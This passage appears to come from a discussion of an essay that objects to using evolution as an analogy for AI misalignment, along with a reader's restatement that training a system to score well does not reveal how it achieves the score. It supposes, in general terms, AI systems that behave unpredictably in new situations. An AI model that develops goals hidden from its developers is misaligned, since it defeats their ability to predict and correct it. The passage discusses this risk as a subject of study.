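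The essay accepts the existence proof, but objects to using evolution even as a teaching aid. It argues that if the analogy is not accurate enough to prove the stronger conclusion, then people who find that conclusion easier to believe because of it only think they have understood something. This seems too strict, because a comparison can help someone notice a possibility that they then check in other ways. One defender of the analogy uses it this way, to draw attention to features of AI training that could cause misalignment and can then be examined without reference to evolution.

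A reader of the essay stated the underlying argument without mentioning evolution. Training a large system until it scores well does not show developers how it achieves the score, so they cannot be confident about how it will behave in new situations until they have studied it further. The reader considered evolution one piece of evidence for this argument, perhaps the best known, but thought the argument would hold without it.
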